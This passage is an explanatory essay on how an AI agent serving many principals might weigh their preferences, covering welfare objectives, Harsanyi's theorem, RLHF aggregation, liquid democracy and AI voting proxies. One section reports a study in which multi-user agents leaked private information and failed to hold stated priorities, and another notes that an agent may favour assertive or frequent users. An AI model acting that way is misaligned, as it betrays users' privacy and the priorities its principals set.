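The thirty get nothing when the agent maximizes the sum, but they still have influence. If Y were worth 5 to each of them instead of 3, it would score 710 and win. A smaller group might have no influence. If utilities can't exceed 10, sixteen members could gain at most 160 points from Y, while the other 84 would lose 168, so the agent would choose X whatever the sixteen wanted.

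Maximin ignores the size of the groups, so it would pick Z even if 99 members preferred X and only one lived upstairs. The Nash product would pick Y in that case, but only because X gives the one member exactly zero. If X gave that member a thousandth of a point, X would win. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), a study of how to allocate resources without exposing individuals' data, uses the sum partly because one person with a welfare of zero forces both other objectives to zero. It also acknowledges the standard objection that the sum treats a world where half the people have 1 and half have 0 as equal to one where everyone has 0.5.

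This sensitivity gives members a reason to lie. Under maximin, a single downstairs member could claim that Z is worth only 1 to him, and the agent would switch to Y, which he prefers. Under the sum, the thirty could get Y by exaggerating how much they like it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang, 2020) proposes learning people's preferences from what they do. In its model, people first earn rewards through their own work, and a robot then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. If enough of the rewards come from people's own work, they do best by working towards what they really want, which reveals their preferences. It's hard to see what work could play this role in a decision about a roof.

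#### What models do without an explicit objective

An agent with no given objective will still favour some deals over others. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 problems about dividing goods, including ten from an earlier study with human participants. They gave each model every problem 100 times. People often chose the division with the smallest gap between winners and losers, but the models rarely did. Unless the researchers explicitly asked for fairness, the models tended to maximise total utility.

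Minimizing the gap also differs from maximin. In one of the paper's examples, two people can get 35 each if the planner throws one item away, or 45 and 65 if it doesn't. Maximin picks the second division because the worse-off person gets more.

The models' choices depended on the task, which is the most relevant finding for a pooled agent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose equal divisions when given a menu of finished ones. The same agent might therefore apply one standard when it drafts an offer to a roofing firm and another when it compares the replies. Newer models may behave differently, but an association would have to test this for its own agent.

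Stating the objective doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe the general task as maximising a weighted sum of users' utilities within limits on what the agent may do or disclose. They tested 26 models in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it, and the agent must decide whom to follow. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on.

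These tests supplied the priorities in advance, so they measured whether models could follow a rule, not whether they could find a fair compromise. The task is difficult partly because the interfaces merge everyone's messages into a single user's turn. According to the paper, a model without a clear rule may favour assertive wording or people who appear often. In the association, the agent could give extra weight to a neighbour who writes to it every evening.

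### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

The best-known argument for the sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from three assumptions. Each person's choices between risky options follow the axioms of expected utility, which means they choose as if maximising the average of some utility function. The group's choices, or here the agent's, follow the same axioms. And if every person is indifferent between two options, so is the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum,

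W(a) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ(a) + constant.

If the agent also prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

The proof starts from the third assumption, which means that W can depend only on the members' utilities. A coin flip between two deals has an expected utility halfway between theirs, for each member and for the agent. A function that preserves these halfway points and all other mixtures must be linear, so W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

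A small example shows why maximin doesn't fit. Suppose Ines and her neighbour Marek both want a storage room. The agent can give it to Ines, for utilities of (10, 0), give it to Marek, for (0, 10), or make them share it, for (4, 4). Both would rather flip a coin for the room than share it, because the flip gives each an expected utility of 5. If the agent applies maximin to the final outcomes, it scores both results of the flip at zero and makes them share, which both like less. If it applies maximin to expected utilities, it chooses the flip, but it then values the flip at 5 and both possible results at zero, which violates the axioms of expected utility. The Nash product has the same problem.

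One reply is that the axioms are too strict for groups. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a coin flip can be fairer than handing the room to one person, even if the final result is the same. An agent that cares about giving both people a chance would have to reject Harsanyi's second assumption, which doesn't seem unreasonable.

The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the weights. As *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out, some people's wishes may count for more than others'. An agent that gives Ines 99 per cent of the weight and Marek 1 per cent satisfies all three assumptions. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone with an equal chance of becoming any member of the group should rationally choose the option with the highest average utility. If that person had a 70 per cent chance of living downstairs, the average would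 be 7 for X, 6.5 for Y and 5 for Z, so they would choose X. John Rawls, who also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, thought they would protect the worst-off position instead.

### Comparing utilities between people

All these calculations assume that a utility of 5 means the same upstairs as downstairs. Expected utility theory doesn't justify that assumption, because the agent could double all of Ines's numbers and they would still describe exactly the same choices.

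Doubling the utilities of the thirty gives them 0 for X, 6 for Y and 10 for Z. The sums become 700, 740 and 650, so an agent maximizing the sum now picks Y. Under maximin, the agent also switches to Y, because the lowest utility is 6 under Y and 5 under Z. Under the Nash product, it still picks Y, because doubling multiplies the product for every deal by the same factor. The agent now picks Y under all three objectives, although no member's preferences have changed.

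The sum requires the agent to compare gains and losses between members, such as whether two points for a downstairs member equal two points for an upstairs one. Maximin requires it to compare levels, to see who is worst off. The Nash product needs neither comparison, but as a result it would give the thirty no extra weight even if the noise really would make them suffer twice as much as their neighbours.

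Many economists reject such comparisons altogether. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by drawing on the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. The idea is attractive in principle, but an agent could hardly measure this unit by talking with members about a roof, and using it would give extra weight to people who notice finer differences.

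A simpler method rescales everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 10. This gives a member who barely cares the same range as one who can't sleep after a night shift. Asking what each member would pay for quiet mornings also gives a common unit, but rich members can afford to name larger amounts. Each of these methods gives some members more influence than others, so the association has to choose one openly or let the agent's designer choose for it.

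### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also requires that the principals agree on probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out what an agent should do when they disagree. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. Critch proves that such a policy uses each principal's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that principal, and shifts weight over time towards the principals whose beliefs better predict what the agent observes.

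*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot dividing a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot's policy is to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

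Fixed weights can't produce this policy. If Alice has weight *r*, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). When *r* is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside this range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the cake's colour. At either boundary, it may split the cake or give it all to one particular person, but it still can't give it to Alice in one case and Bob in the other.

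Critch's rule multiplies each principal's weight by the probability they gave to what the agent observed:

new weightᵢ = wᵢPᵢ(o) / Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(o).

Suppose Ines and Marek share an agent and start with half the weight each. Before the builders open up the roof, Ines puts the chance of rotten timber at 0.9 and Marek puts it at 0.3. The builders find rot. The agent multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to rot, so Ines gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Marek gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, a ratio of 3 to 1.

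The arrangement is a bet with influence over the agent as the stake, and both had reason to accept it beforehand because each expected to end up with more of it than the other. If the timber had been sound, the weights would have been 0.05 for Ines and 0.35 for Marek, a ratio of 1 to 7, or 0.125 and 0.875 as shares of the total. By her own beliefs, Ines expected an average share of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.69. By his, Marek expected 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.875, also about 0.69.

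Marek may see the deal differently once the builders have found the rot. He now has a quarter of the weight in the agent's remaining decisions, including the colour of the tiles and when the drilling starts each morning. His forecast may have been reasonable, and being wrong about timber doesn't make his sleep less important. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must still be willing to uphold the deal after such bets settle. If Marek can demand equal weights again whenever he loses, Ines has no reason to accept the bet.

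After five observations like this one, the weights are 243 to 1, and Marek has practically no influence. A principal who gives zero probability to something that then happens loses all influence permanently. Poorly informed principals could therefore lose their say by agreeing to terms that looked good to them at the start. Guaranteeing each principal a minimum weight would prevent this, but the agent would have to give up some policies that everyone preferred beforehand.

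Critch assumes that the principals already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Marek hadn't read the surveyor's letter, he would do better to read it than to bet against it. Critch also notes that principals might misreport their beliefs, and that Pareto optimality is too weak by itself, since an agent that served only Ines would be Pareto-optimal.

### Hidden averages in preference training

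The association can at least ask which objective its agent uses. The language model inside the agent has already been through another kind of pooling, in which its developers may not have chosen any weights deliberately. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual method assumes that the probability of people preferring response *a* to *b* is

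p(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the score. There is only one score per response, however much people disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this treats the people who compare responses as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons of responses but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who made each comparison. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the reward model's scores rank responses by a voting rule called *Borda count*. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

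Suppose the 100 members compare the three roof deals in pairs. The seventy prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and the thirty have the opposite order. X beats each of the others with 70 per cent of the votes, so its Borda count is 0.7. Y gets 0.3 against X and 0.7 against Z, so it averages 0.5, and Z gets 0.3. X wins, as it did under the sum, but now the thirty cannot change the result. The most they can do for Y is to rank it first and Z second, which raises Y's count to (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65. They would need to be more than a third of the members to make Y win.

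When a reward model is trained on many users' comparisons, how strongly each user feels makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps with college admissions in the United States. Most of its users are well off and find information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, slightly annoying. For poorer students, the information may determine whether they can afford college. If 80 users each lose one point from seeing it and 20 each gain ten, the total gain is 200 and the total loss is 80, but a reward model trained on their comparisons still learns to leave the grant out.

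Ignoring intensity isn't always bad, because following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. They also prove that, if hidden context causes the same kind of random variation for every response, the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average utility. The two rankings can differ when some responses are far more divisive than others.

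#### Other ways to lose a minority's ratings

Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems have done this, and it changes the rule from Borda to *Copeland*, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. A 51 to 49 result then counts the same as a unanimous one. If the same seventy people out of a hundred always agree, the other thirty have no effect on the reward model.

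The winner also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose someone adds two near-copies of Y to the list of deals, each slightly worse for everyone than the one before. Y now gets 0.3 against X, 1 against each copy and 0.7 against Z, for an average of 0.75. X still averages 0.7, so Y wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses in crowded groups, but someone must decide how similar two responses have to be to count as near-copies.

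Training can then amplify a majority. In the standard formula, the trained model chooses response *y* with a probability proportional to

π_base(y) e^(βr(y)),

where π_base(y) is its probability before this training and β controls how strongly the model pursues high scores. Take two responses that start out equally likely and that people prefer 70 to 30. With β = 1, the model gives the popular response 70 per cent of the time. With β = 5, it gives it 98.6 per cent of the time. Researchers call the extreme form *preference collapse*.

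*Nash learning from human feedback* (unrelated to the Nash product) looks for a policy that does well in pairwise comparisons against any alternative, instead of using a single score. Halpern and colleagues report that it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare among methods that use the same anonymous comparisons. But if one response beats every other by majority, the unregularised version always gives that response, so the thirty members upstairs would be no better off.

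Part of the problem is the data, which consists of people's choices between two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. Halpern and colleagues explain why one comparison per person is also too little for objectives that protect the worst off. If half the people choose each response, everyone might be nearly indifferent, or the two halves might strongly disagree. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart.

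#### Training methods that protect minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested this on a well-known dataset in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of their model explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The drop shows that the model is missing something, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

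*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) estimates a separate reward for each group, then trains one model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This is maximin applied to groups, so the result depends on who defines the groups. If the objective treats the upper floors as a single group, it doesn't protect an upstairs member who cares only about the price.

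Several newer methods keep the groups' signals separate for longer. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single reward weights groups by how often they appear in the data, and reports that separate rewards narrowed the gaps between groups in a controlled experiment. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a model that mostly reflects the majority, then further trains copies of it on each minority's data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response with the reward standards of the relevant preference group. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) keeps one reward model but adds fairness constraints between groups.

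Separate rewards are most useful when the system can give different people different answers. For example, a chatbot can tell one student about grants and another about campus sports. But the association has to buy a single roof, so keeping the thirty members' reward separate only delays the decision about how much weight to give it.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a proportional method that doesn't require group labels. It uses the comparisons to infer what the groups' shares of the population could be, then aligns the model's behaviour with those shares. For one roof, that would mean something like a lottery in which Z has a 30 per cent chance. This makes more sense for an agent that takes hundreds of small decisions, much as proportional voting rules work better over many decisions. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026), which studies how to condense many people's rankings,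 finds that one kind of proportionality can't be guaranteed in general, but can be if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning the options lie on a line and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. Roof budgets might qualify, but a choice that also involves noise and colour probably wouldn't.

Developers can also choose which people to ask more often. AI-generated labels are cheap but less accurate for some individuals than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) prioritises a chosen group and people whom the AI labels represent poorly when collecting human labels. With human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons, its method closed 75 to 86 per cent of the average gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels alone and training on entirely correct labels. The association's agent could similarly direct its questions to the members whose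 wishes it finds hardest to predict.

The more a system adapts to small groups, the easier it may be for someone to manipulate one of those groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the risk of over-personalisation.

### Pooling for bargaining power

People also share an agent because large customers get better prices. Suppose three housing associations, A, B and C, need new roofs. If all three buy together, they save €90,000. A and B alone would save €70,000, any other pair would save €30,000, and a single association would save nothing.

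If each association gets €30,000, A and B have €60,000 between them, but they could get €70,000 by leaving C out. The three objectives from the roof negotiation don't prevent this, because none of them accounts for what two associations could get without the third. With a disagreement point of zero for each association and utility equal to money, maximin and the Nash product both lead to equal shares, and the sum is the same however the total is divided.

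The *core* is the set of ways to divide the full savings that give every group of members at least what it could save alone, so that no group can do better by leaving. Here A and B must get at least €70,000 together, which leaves C at most €20,000. The core also includes the division that gives A and B €45,000 each and C nothing, so a stable agreement can leave the weakest member with no gain.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each participant its average contribution over every order in which they could join. For participant *i* among *n*, the formula is

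φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers all groups S without *i*. With three associations, there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds (€ thousand) | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |

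A and B now get about €73,300 together, more than they could save without C, so they have no reason to leave. C gets €16,700, which is less than an equal share but much better than nothing.

The Shapley value isn't always stable, however. If any two associations could save €80,000 without the third, and all three together still saved €90,000, the Shapley value would give each association €30,000, and any two would gain by leaving. No other division would be stable either, so the core, which is the set of stable divisions, would be empty. Each pair would need at least €80,000, or €240,000 across the three pairs. That total counts every association twice, so the three would need to save at least €120,000 together.

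It also rewards bargaining power rather than need. C gets the same €16,700 whether its roof is old or leaking. The calculation also requires a figure for every possible group. With 100 members there are about 10³⁰ groups, so an agent would have to estimate the value from a sample of the orders in which members could join.

Any objective can protect a minority only so far, because the other principals can leave. Critch warns that principals who dislike the terms may obtain separate agents that compete with each other. Suppose the seventy downstairs members could negotiate alone and get a deal worth 7 to each. They would reject Z, which maximin recommends, because it gives them only 5, but they would still accept Y. If they could get 9 alone, only X would keep them in the agreement, and X gives the thirty nothing. The thirty are safer than C in one respect, because the seventy can't replace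 the roof over their own half of the building without replacing the rest.

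## Passing on and concentrating votes

Members of the housing association can also give their votes to someone else. Suppose the next ballot asks whether the lift motor will last another ten years, and Ines knows nothing about motors. She could leave the vote to her own proxy, pick one of a few ready-made proxies that outside groups published, or give her vote to Marek, who may pass it on to a retired engineer on the second floor. The last option is *transferable delegation*, and a voting system built on it is usually called *liquid democracy*.

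| | Own proxy | Published proxy | Transferable delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who casts Ines's vote | A proxy that acts only for her | A copy of a proxy that votes the same way for everyone who picks it | Whoever is at the end of the chain |
| How she takes it back | She corrects the proxy or votes herself before the count | She picks another proxy or votes herself | She cancels her delegation to Marek, and the engineer loses her vote too |
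| Where power can gather | With the company whose model runs most of the proxies | With the publishers of popular proxies | With a few people at the ends of many chains |

Ines can skip the interview by choosing a published proxy, but she has to accept its whole programme. If 55 of the 100 members pick a proxy called Low Cost, it decides every yes-or-no item alone. The other 45 members cannot change the result until at least five of the 55 switch. The 55 have no say on single items either, because Low Cost follows its published programme rather than their instructions.

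With transferable delegation, people who delegate their own vote also pass on the votes they have received. If three neighbours have given Ines their votes and she gives hers to Marek, he receives four, and he loses all four if she changes her mind. Delegations can also form a loop, for example if Marek delegates back to Ines. LiquidFeedback, the platform that the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, ignores such loops.

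### The value of independent votes

The motor question has a right answer, although nobody knows it yet. On questions like this, a large group can be much more reliable than any of its members. The *jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is about *n* voters who choose between two answers. Each is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *n* is odd, the probability of a correct majority is

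P(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. One voter who is right 60 per cent of the time is no great help, but a majority of 11 such voters is right about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

Delegation replaces many votes with fewer, better ones, which can make the group less accurate. *Liquid Democracy* (Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia, 2018) gives an example in which everyone knows the same expert, who is right 80 per cent of the time, while everyone else is right two thirds of the time. If all 101 people in such a group vote, the majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all delegate to the expert, the group is right 80 per cent of the time, even though every delegation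 went to someone more competent.

#### Why careful delegation isn't enough

A smarter delegation rule might avoid this. Kahng and colleagues proved that no *local* rule can rule it out, meaning a rule in which each voter's choice depends only on the people they know and on which of those people are more competent than they are by some margin. They compare a delegation rule M with direct voting D in a network of voters G:

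gain(M, G) = P_M(G) − P_D(G),

where P is the probability of a correct decision. They then ask for two things.

- *Positive gain* requires a fixed number γ > 0 such that, for every large enough number of voters, the gain is at least γ in at least one network.
- *Do no harm* requires that, for every ε > 0, the gain is at least −ε in every network with enough voters.

Both conditions are weak. The first requires that delegation help in at least some cases, and the second that it never do noticeable damage in large groups. Direct voting meets only the second. The theorem is that no local rule meets both, even if people only delegate to someone more competent.

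A rule with positive gain must make somebody delegate. Suppose a voter knows *m* people, *k* of them clearly more competent, and the rule makes this voter delegate to one of the *k* with total probability ρ. For their proof, Kahng and colleagues build a network with a huge number of such voters, all of whom know the same *k* more competent people. None of these voters can tell that the others are delegating to the same few people, so the rule still makes each of them delegate with probability ρ.

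In a simple version, there are 20,000 voters. Half of them are right 60 per cent of the time and know the same expert, who is right 80 per cent of the time. Each of these voters delegates to the expert with probability one half. The other half know no experts, never delegate and are right 42 per cent of the time. If everybody votes, about 10,200 votes are correct on average, and the majority is right about 99.8 per cent of the time. With delegation, the expert controls about 5,000 votes. When the expert is wrong, only about 7,200 votes are correct, so the majority is wrong too. The group is therefore right only as often as the expert, 80 per cent of the time.

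More experts would make the loss smaller but wouldn't remove it. If each of the *k* experts is right with probability *p*, they are all wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and this probability doesn't change when more voters join.

A rule that isn't local can avoid the problem by limiting how many votes one person may receive. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) points out that this requires a central planner to monitor and control delegations. The association's secretary could do that fairly easily, but in a national system the planner would have considerable power.

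*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) proposes encrypting people's choices of delegate until voting has closed. This would prevent people from choosing a delegate because of the votes that delegate already has, or pressuring those who chose someone else. But voters couldn't check where their votes would end up while they still had time to take them back.

### What people do when they can delegate

The theorem is about the worst possible network. Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues (2021) study more typical ones in *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*. In their models, anyone can delegate to anyone else, and people's competence and their choice of delegate are random. They prove that, with high probability, delegation does no harm if average competence rises by enough and the largest share of votes held by any one voter approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

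In one model, people delegate less often the more competent they are, and those who delegate pick someone at random. Average competence still rises because the people who keep their votes tend to know more. The largest number of votes held by one person grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of voters. In another model, people delegate at a fixed rate but favour competent delegates, and the result is similar.

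Berinsky and colleagues also ran six experiments with 168 people in groups of 14 to 50 who already knew each other. For each topic, such as landmarks or upcoming football matches, participants either answered eight questions or delegated all eight to someone in the group. Later they answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could compare results with and without delegation for the same people. Participants delegated a little under half the time. Less competent people delegated more, and competent people received more delegations, as the models assume. In one experiment, though, more than half the votes went to a single person.

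This has also happened outside the laboratory. A linguistics professor in the German Pirate Party collected so many votes that, according to *Der Spiegel*, his vote was "like a decree". Kahng and colleagues cite a study of the party's platform which found that powerful delegates voted reasonably and didn't abuse their position. Even so, members who disagreed with those delegates had little influence.

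#### Too much delegation

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, found that people delegate too much. They first proved that, in a group with experts and at least two non-experts, some amount of delegation always beats having everybody vote. The right amount is small, however. In their first experiment, participants guessed which of two boxes held a prize. The computer gave each of them a hint and told them how reliable it was: 70 per cent for experts, and between 50 and 70 per cent for everyone else. These are the theoretical chances of a correct group decision:

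| Group | Everyone votes | Best use of delegation | Best use of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, 1 expert | 71.7% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| 15 people, 3 experts | 83.2% | 84.3% | 84.9% |

To get the gains from delegation, non-experts should have delegated about 22 per cent of the time in the small groups and 16 per cent in the large ones. They delegated two to three and a half times as often as that. In rounds where they could abstain but not delegate, they abstained about as often as the theory recommends.

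The effects on accuracy were too small to be statistically significant, so Mooers and colleagues used the data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times. They looked only at decisions where delegation and universal voting led to different results. Universal voting was right more often in 70 per cent of the simulations for groups of five and 67 per cent for groups of 15. In groups of five, universal voting was typically right in about 54 per cent of those decisions and delegation in 46 per cent. Abstention did slightly better than universal voting.

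A second experiment replaced the hints with a visual task. 550 online participants watched a cloud of moving dots for one second, some of which drifted left or right together, and then reported the direction. Participants didn't know exactly how accurate they or the experts were. Delegation was again much more common than abstention, and groups with delegation were the least accurate at all three sizes, including groups of 125.

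Mooers and colleagues suspect that people compare themselves with the expert and forget the other voters. Someone whose hint is 55 per cent reliable sees an expert with 70 per cent and delegates, which would be right if only those two were deciding. Ines could easily make the same mistake with a published proxy. It may well be more reliable than she is on lift motors, but she also needs to know how many of her neighbours are relying on it. If she has nothing to add, abstaining may help the group more than giving a popular proxy another vote.

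### Many proxies, one model

Even when nobody delegates and each member has their own proxy, proxies that use the same language model and read the same inspection report may all make the same mistake. If 101 copies are each right 70 per cent of the time and always agree, their majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for 101 independent people who are individually less accurate. The minutes would show 101 votes and no delegations, but one error could decide the outcome, just as if everyone had delegated to one voter.

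Real proxies wouldn't agree on everything, since their notes differ and their answers are somewhat random. But even rare shared errors limit how accurate a majority can be. Suppose each of 101 proxies is right 65 per cent of the time on nine questions out of ten, and 15 per cent of the time on the tenth, where the model tends to misread the evidence. Each is right 60 per cent of the time overall, like the voters in the jury theorem. The majority is almost always right on the nine questions and almost always wrong on the tenth, so it is right about 90 per cent of the time. A million proxies would do no better. The correlation between any two proxies' errors is only about 0.09, so a test of a few proxies could easily miss the problem.

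*Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies shared errors among delegates. In its model, people choose delegates, then a public signal such as an audit or a misleading report arrives, and then the delegates vote. The signal makes some voters more reliable and others less. The paper proves that delegating to whoever is more competent on average can do harm.

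Suppose ordinary members ignore the manufacturer's report on the motor and are right 60 per cent of the time. Some of their neighbours trust the report, and are right 95 per cent of the time if it is accurate and 45 per cent if it is misleading. If the report is equally likely to be accurate or misleading, these neighbours are right 70 per cent of the time on average, so they look like better voters. In a large group, direct voting is nearly always right. But if everyone else delegates to the neighbours who trust the report, the group is nearly always right when the report is accurate and nearly always wrong when it is misleading. Limiting each delegate to a few votes wouldn't help, because a misleading report makes every delegate more likely to be wrong than right.

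The most cautious rule that Gilbert and colleagues propose lets voters delegate only to people who would do better than they would by some margin, whatever the signal. It works best when the same people are reliable in all circumstances, and may allow very little delegation otherwise. Voters would also have to know how others react to signals that haven't arrived yet. The model assumes they have this information, and the researchers leave the problem of obtaining it to future work.

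Running AI proxies on several different models should help, provided the models don't all rely on the same bad report. It would also help if proxies passed on what their principals know. Ines may have heard the motor grinding at night, and a neighbour may remember when the association last replaced the cables. A hundred proxies add information to the decision if they report such observations, but very little if each only gives the model's opinion.

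#### Beyond the jury theorem

The theorem works in reverse if voters are usually wrong. If 101 independent voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time. In the experiment with moving dots, about one participant in ten did worse than chance over 120 tasks. On a technical question where most people share a misconception, a bigger electorate is more likely to decide wrongly.

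Many votes have no right answer. If seventy members want a cheap roof and thirty want a quiet one, being in the majority doesn't make the seventy more likely to be correct. In these votes, the test of a proxy is whether it votes as its principal wants, and the main danger of a shared model is that proxies' votes drift toward its default opinion.

The motor question is partly of this kind too. How long the motor will last is a matter of fact, but whether to risk a breakdown depends on who has to climb the stairs. If Ines delegates to the engineer, she gets his knowledge but also his attitude to the risk, which may be more relaxed because he lives on the second floor. She might do better if he published an estimate and her own proxy used it to decide, taking her bad knee into account. Results about the accuracy of liquid democracy don't cover this, because they assume that everyone wants the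 same thing.

### Votes in investment funds

Most small investors already leave their votes to someone else. If they own shares through a mutual fund, the fund's manager votes at the shareholder meetings of the companies in it, usually without asking them. But the large managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced programmes that let investors pick a standard voting policy, the earliest in 2021, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. Some policies focus on conventional corporate governance, others on environmental and social issues or on religious principles. Advisory firms write and administer the policies.

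A standard policy is much like a published proxy and has the same drawback. An investor who supports most climate proposals but not those affecting the industry they work in won't find a policy that fits. Few investors choose a policy at all. In Vanguard's pilot, 2 per cent of those eligible took part.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* proposes a separate AI representative for each investor, which would learn from background information, answers to policy questions and the investor's corrections. It would tell the investor how it voted and why. An investor *i* who has put sᵢ into the fund has a voting weight of

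vᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

If πᵢ is the estimated probability that this investor supports a proposal, the fund calculates total support as

Σᵢ vᵢπᵢ.

The proposal leaves open whether to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, which can change the result. Suppose three investors own 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a fund, and their representatives estimate their probabilities of supporting a motion at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. Without rounding, support is 18 + 24 + 9 = 51 per cent, a majority. With rounding, the first investor counts as a no and the other two as a yes, so support is 40 per cent.

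The fund must also decide whether to cast all its votes with the majority of its investors or split them in proportion. If it owns 10 per cent of a company and its investors are split 51 to 49, voting as a block adds 10 percentage points to one side, while splitting the votes adds 5.1 points to one side and 4.9 to the other. Block voting gives the fund more power over the company but leaves a permanent minority of its investors with no influence. Both methods weight investors by how much they have invested, so one with €100,000 in the fund counts a hundred times as much as one with €1,000.

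Investors would have more control than they do with a standard policy, but only if they told their representatives what they wanted. If the fund gave every investor a representative and 98 per cent ignored theirs, the model's guesses could decide most of the fund's votes. Several funds using the same model might then vote alike at thousands of companies. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* mentions a related danger, the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders reacted to each other and worsened a sudden fall in share prices. The law is also unclear about who is responsible if a representative misstates an investor's wishes.

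The paper describes a design but doesn't report a test of it. It suggests comparing the representatives' predictions with investors' real votes on existing proposals, which would be a sensible first step. The comparison should include investors who rarely vote, since the scheme is mainly for them, and check whether errors for different investors tend to go in the same direction.

### Blockchain organisations

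A *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, is a group that manages shared money and rules through software on a blockchain. Members usually vote with tokens, and those with more tokens have more votes. Mooers and colleagues note that several DAOs control billions of dollars and use liquid democracy. Turnout is generally low because members face a stream of technical proposals and a small holder's vote rarely matters.

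In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed giving each member a personal agent that votes for them and asks them when it is unsure. This would replace transferable delegation with one proxy per person, so members could save time without giving their votes to a prominent delegate.

Whether giving every member a voting agent spreads power depends on who owns the tokens. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens, and five large holders own 300,000 of them and always agree. If the other members vote only a tenth of their 700,000 tokens, the five win every time. If every member had an agent, the small holders could outvote them. But if the five owned 510,000 tokens, they would win even at full turnout.

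Personal agents could also create a new block of votes. If most small holders install the same agent and give it few instructions, it will tend to vote their 700,000 tokens the same way, and the model's default positions will determine the outcomes that the five large holders used to decide.

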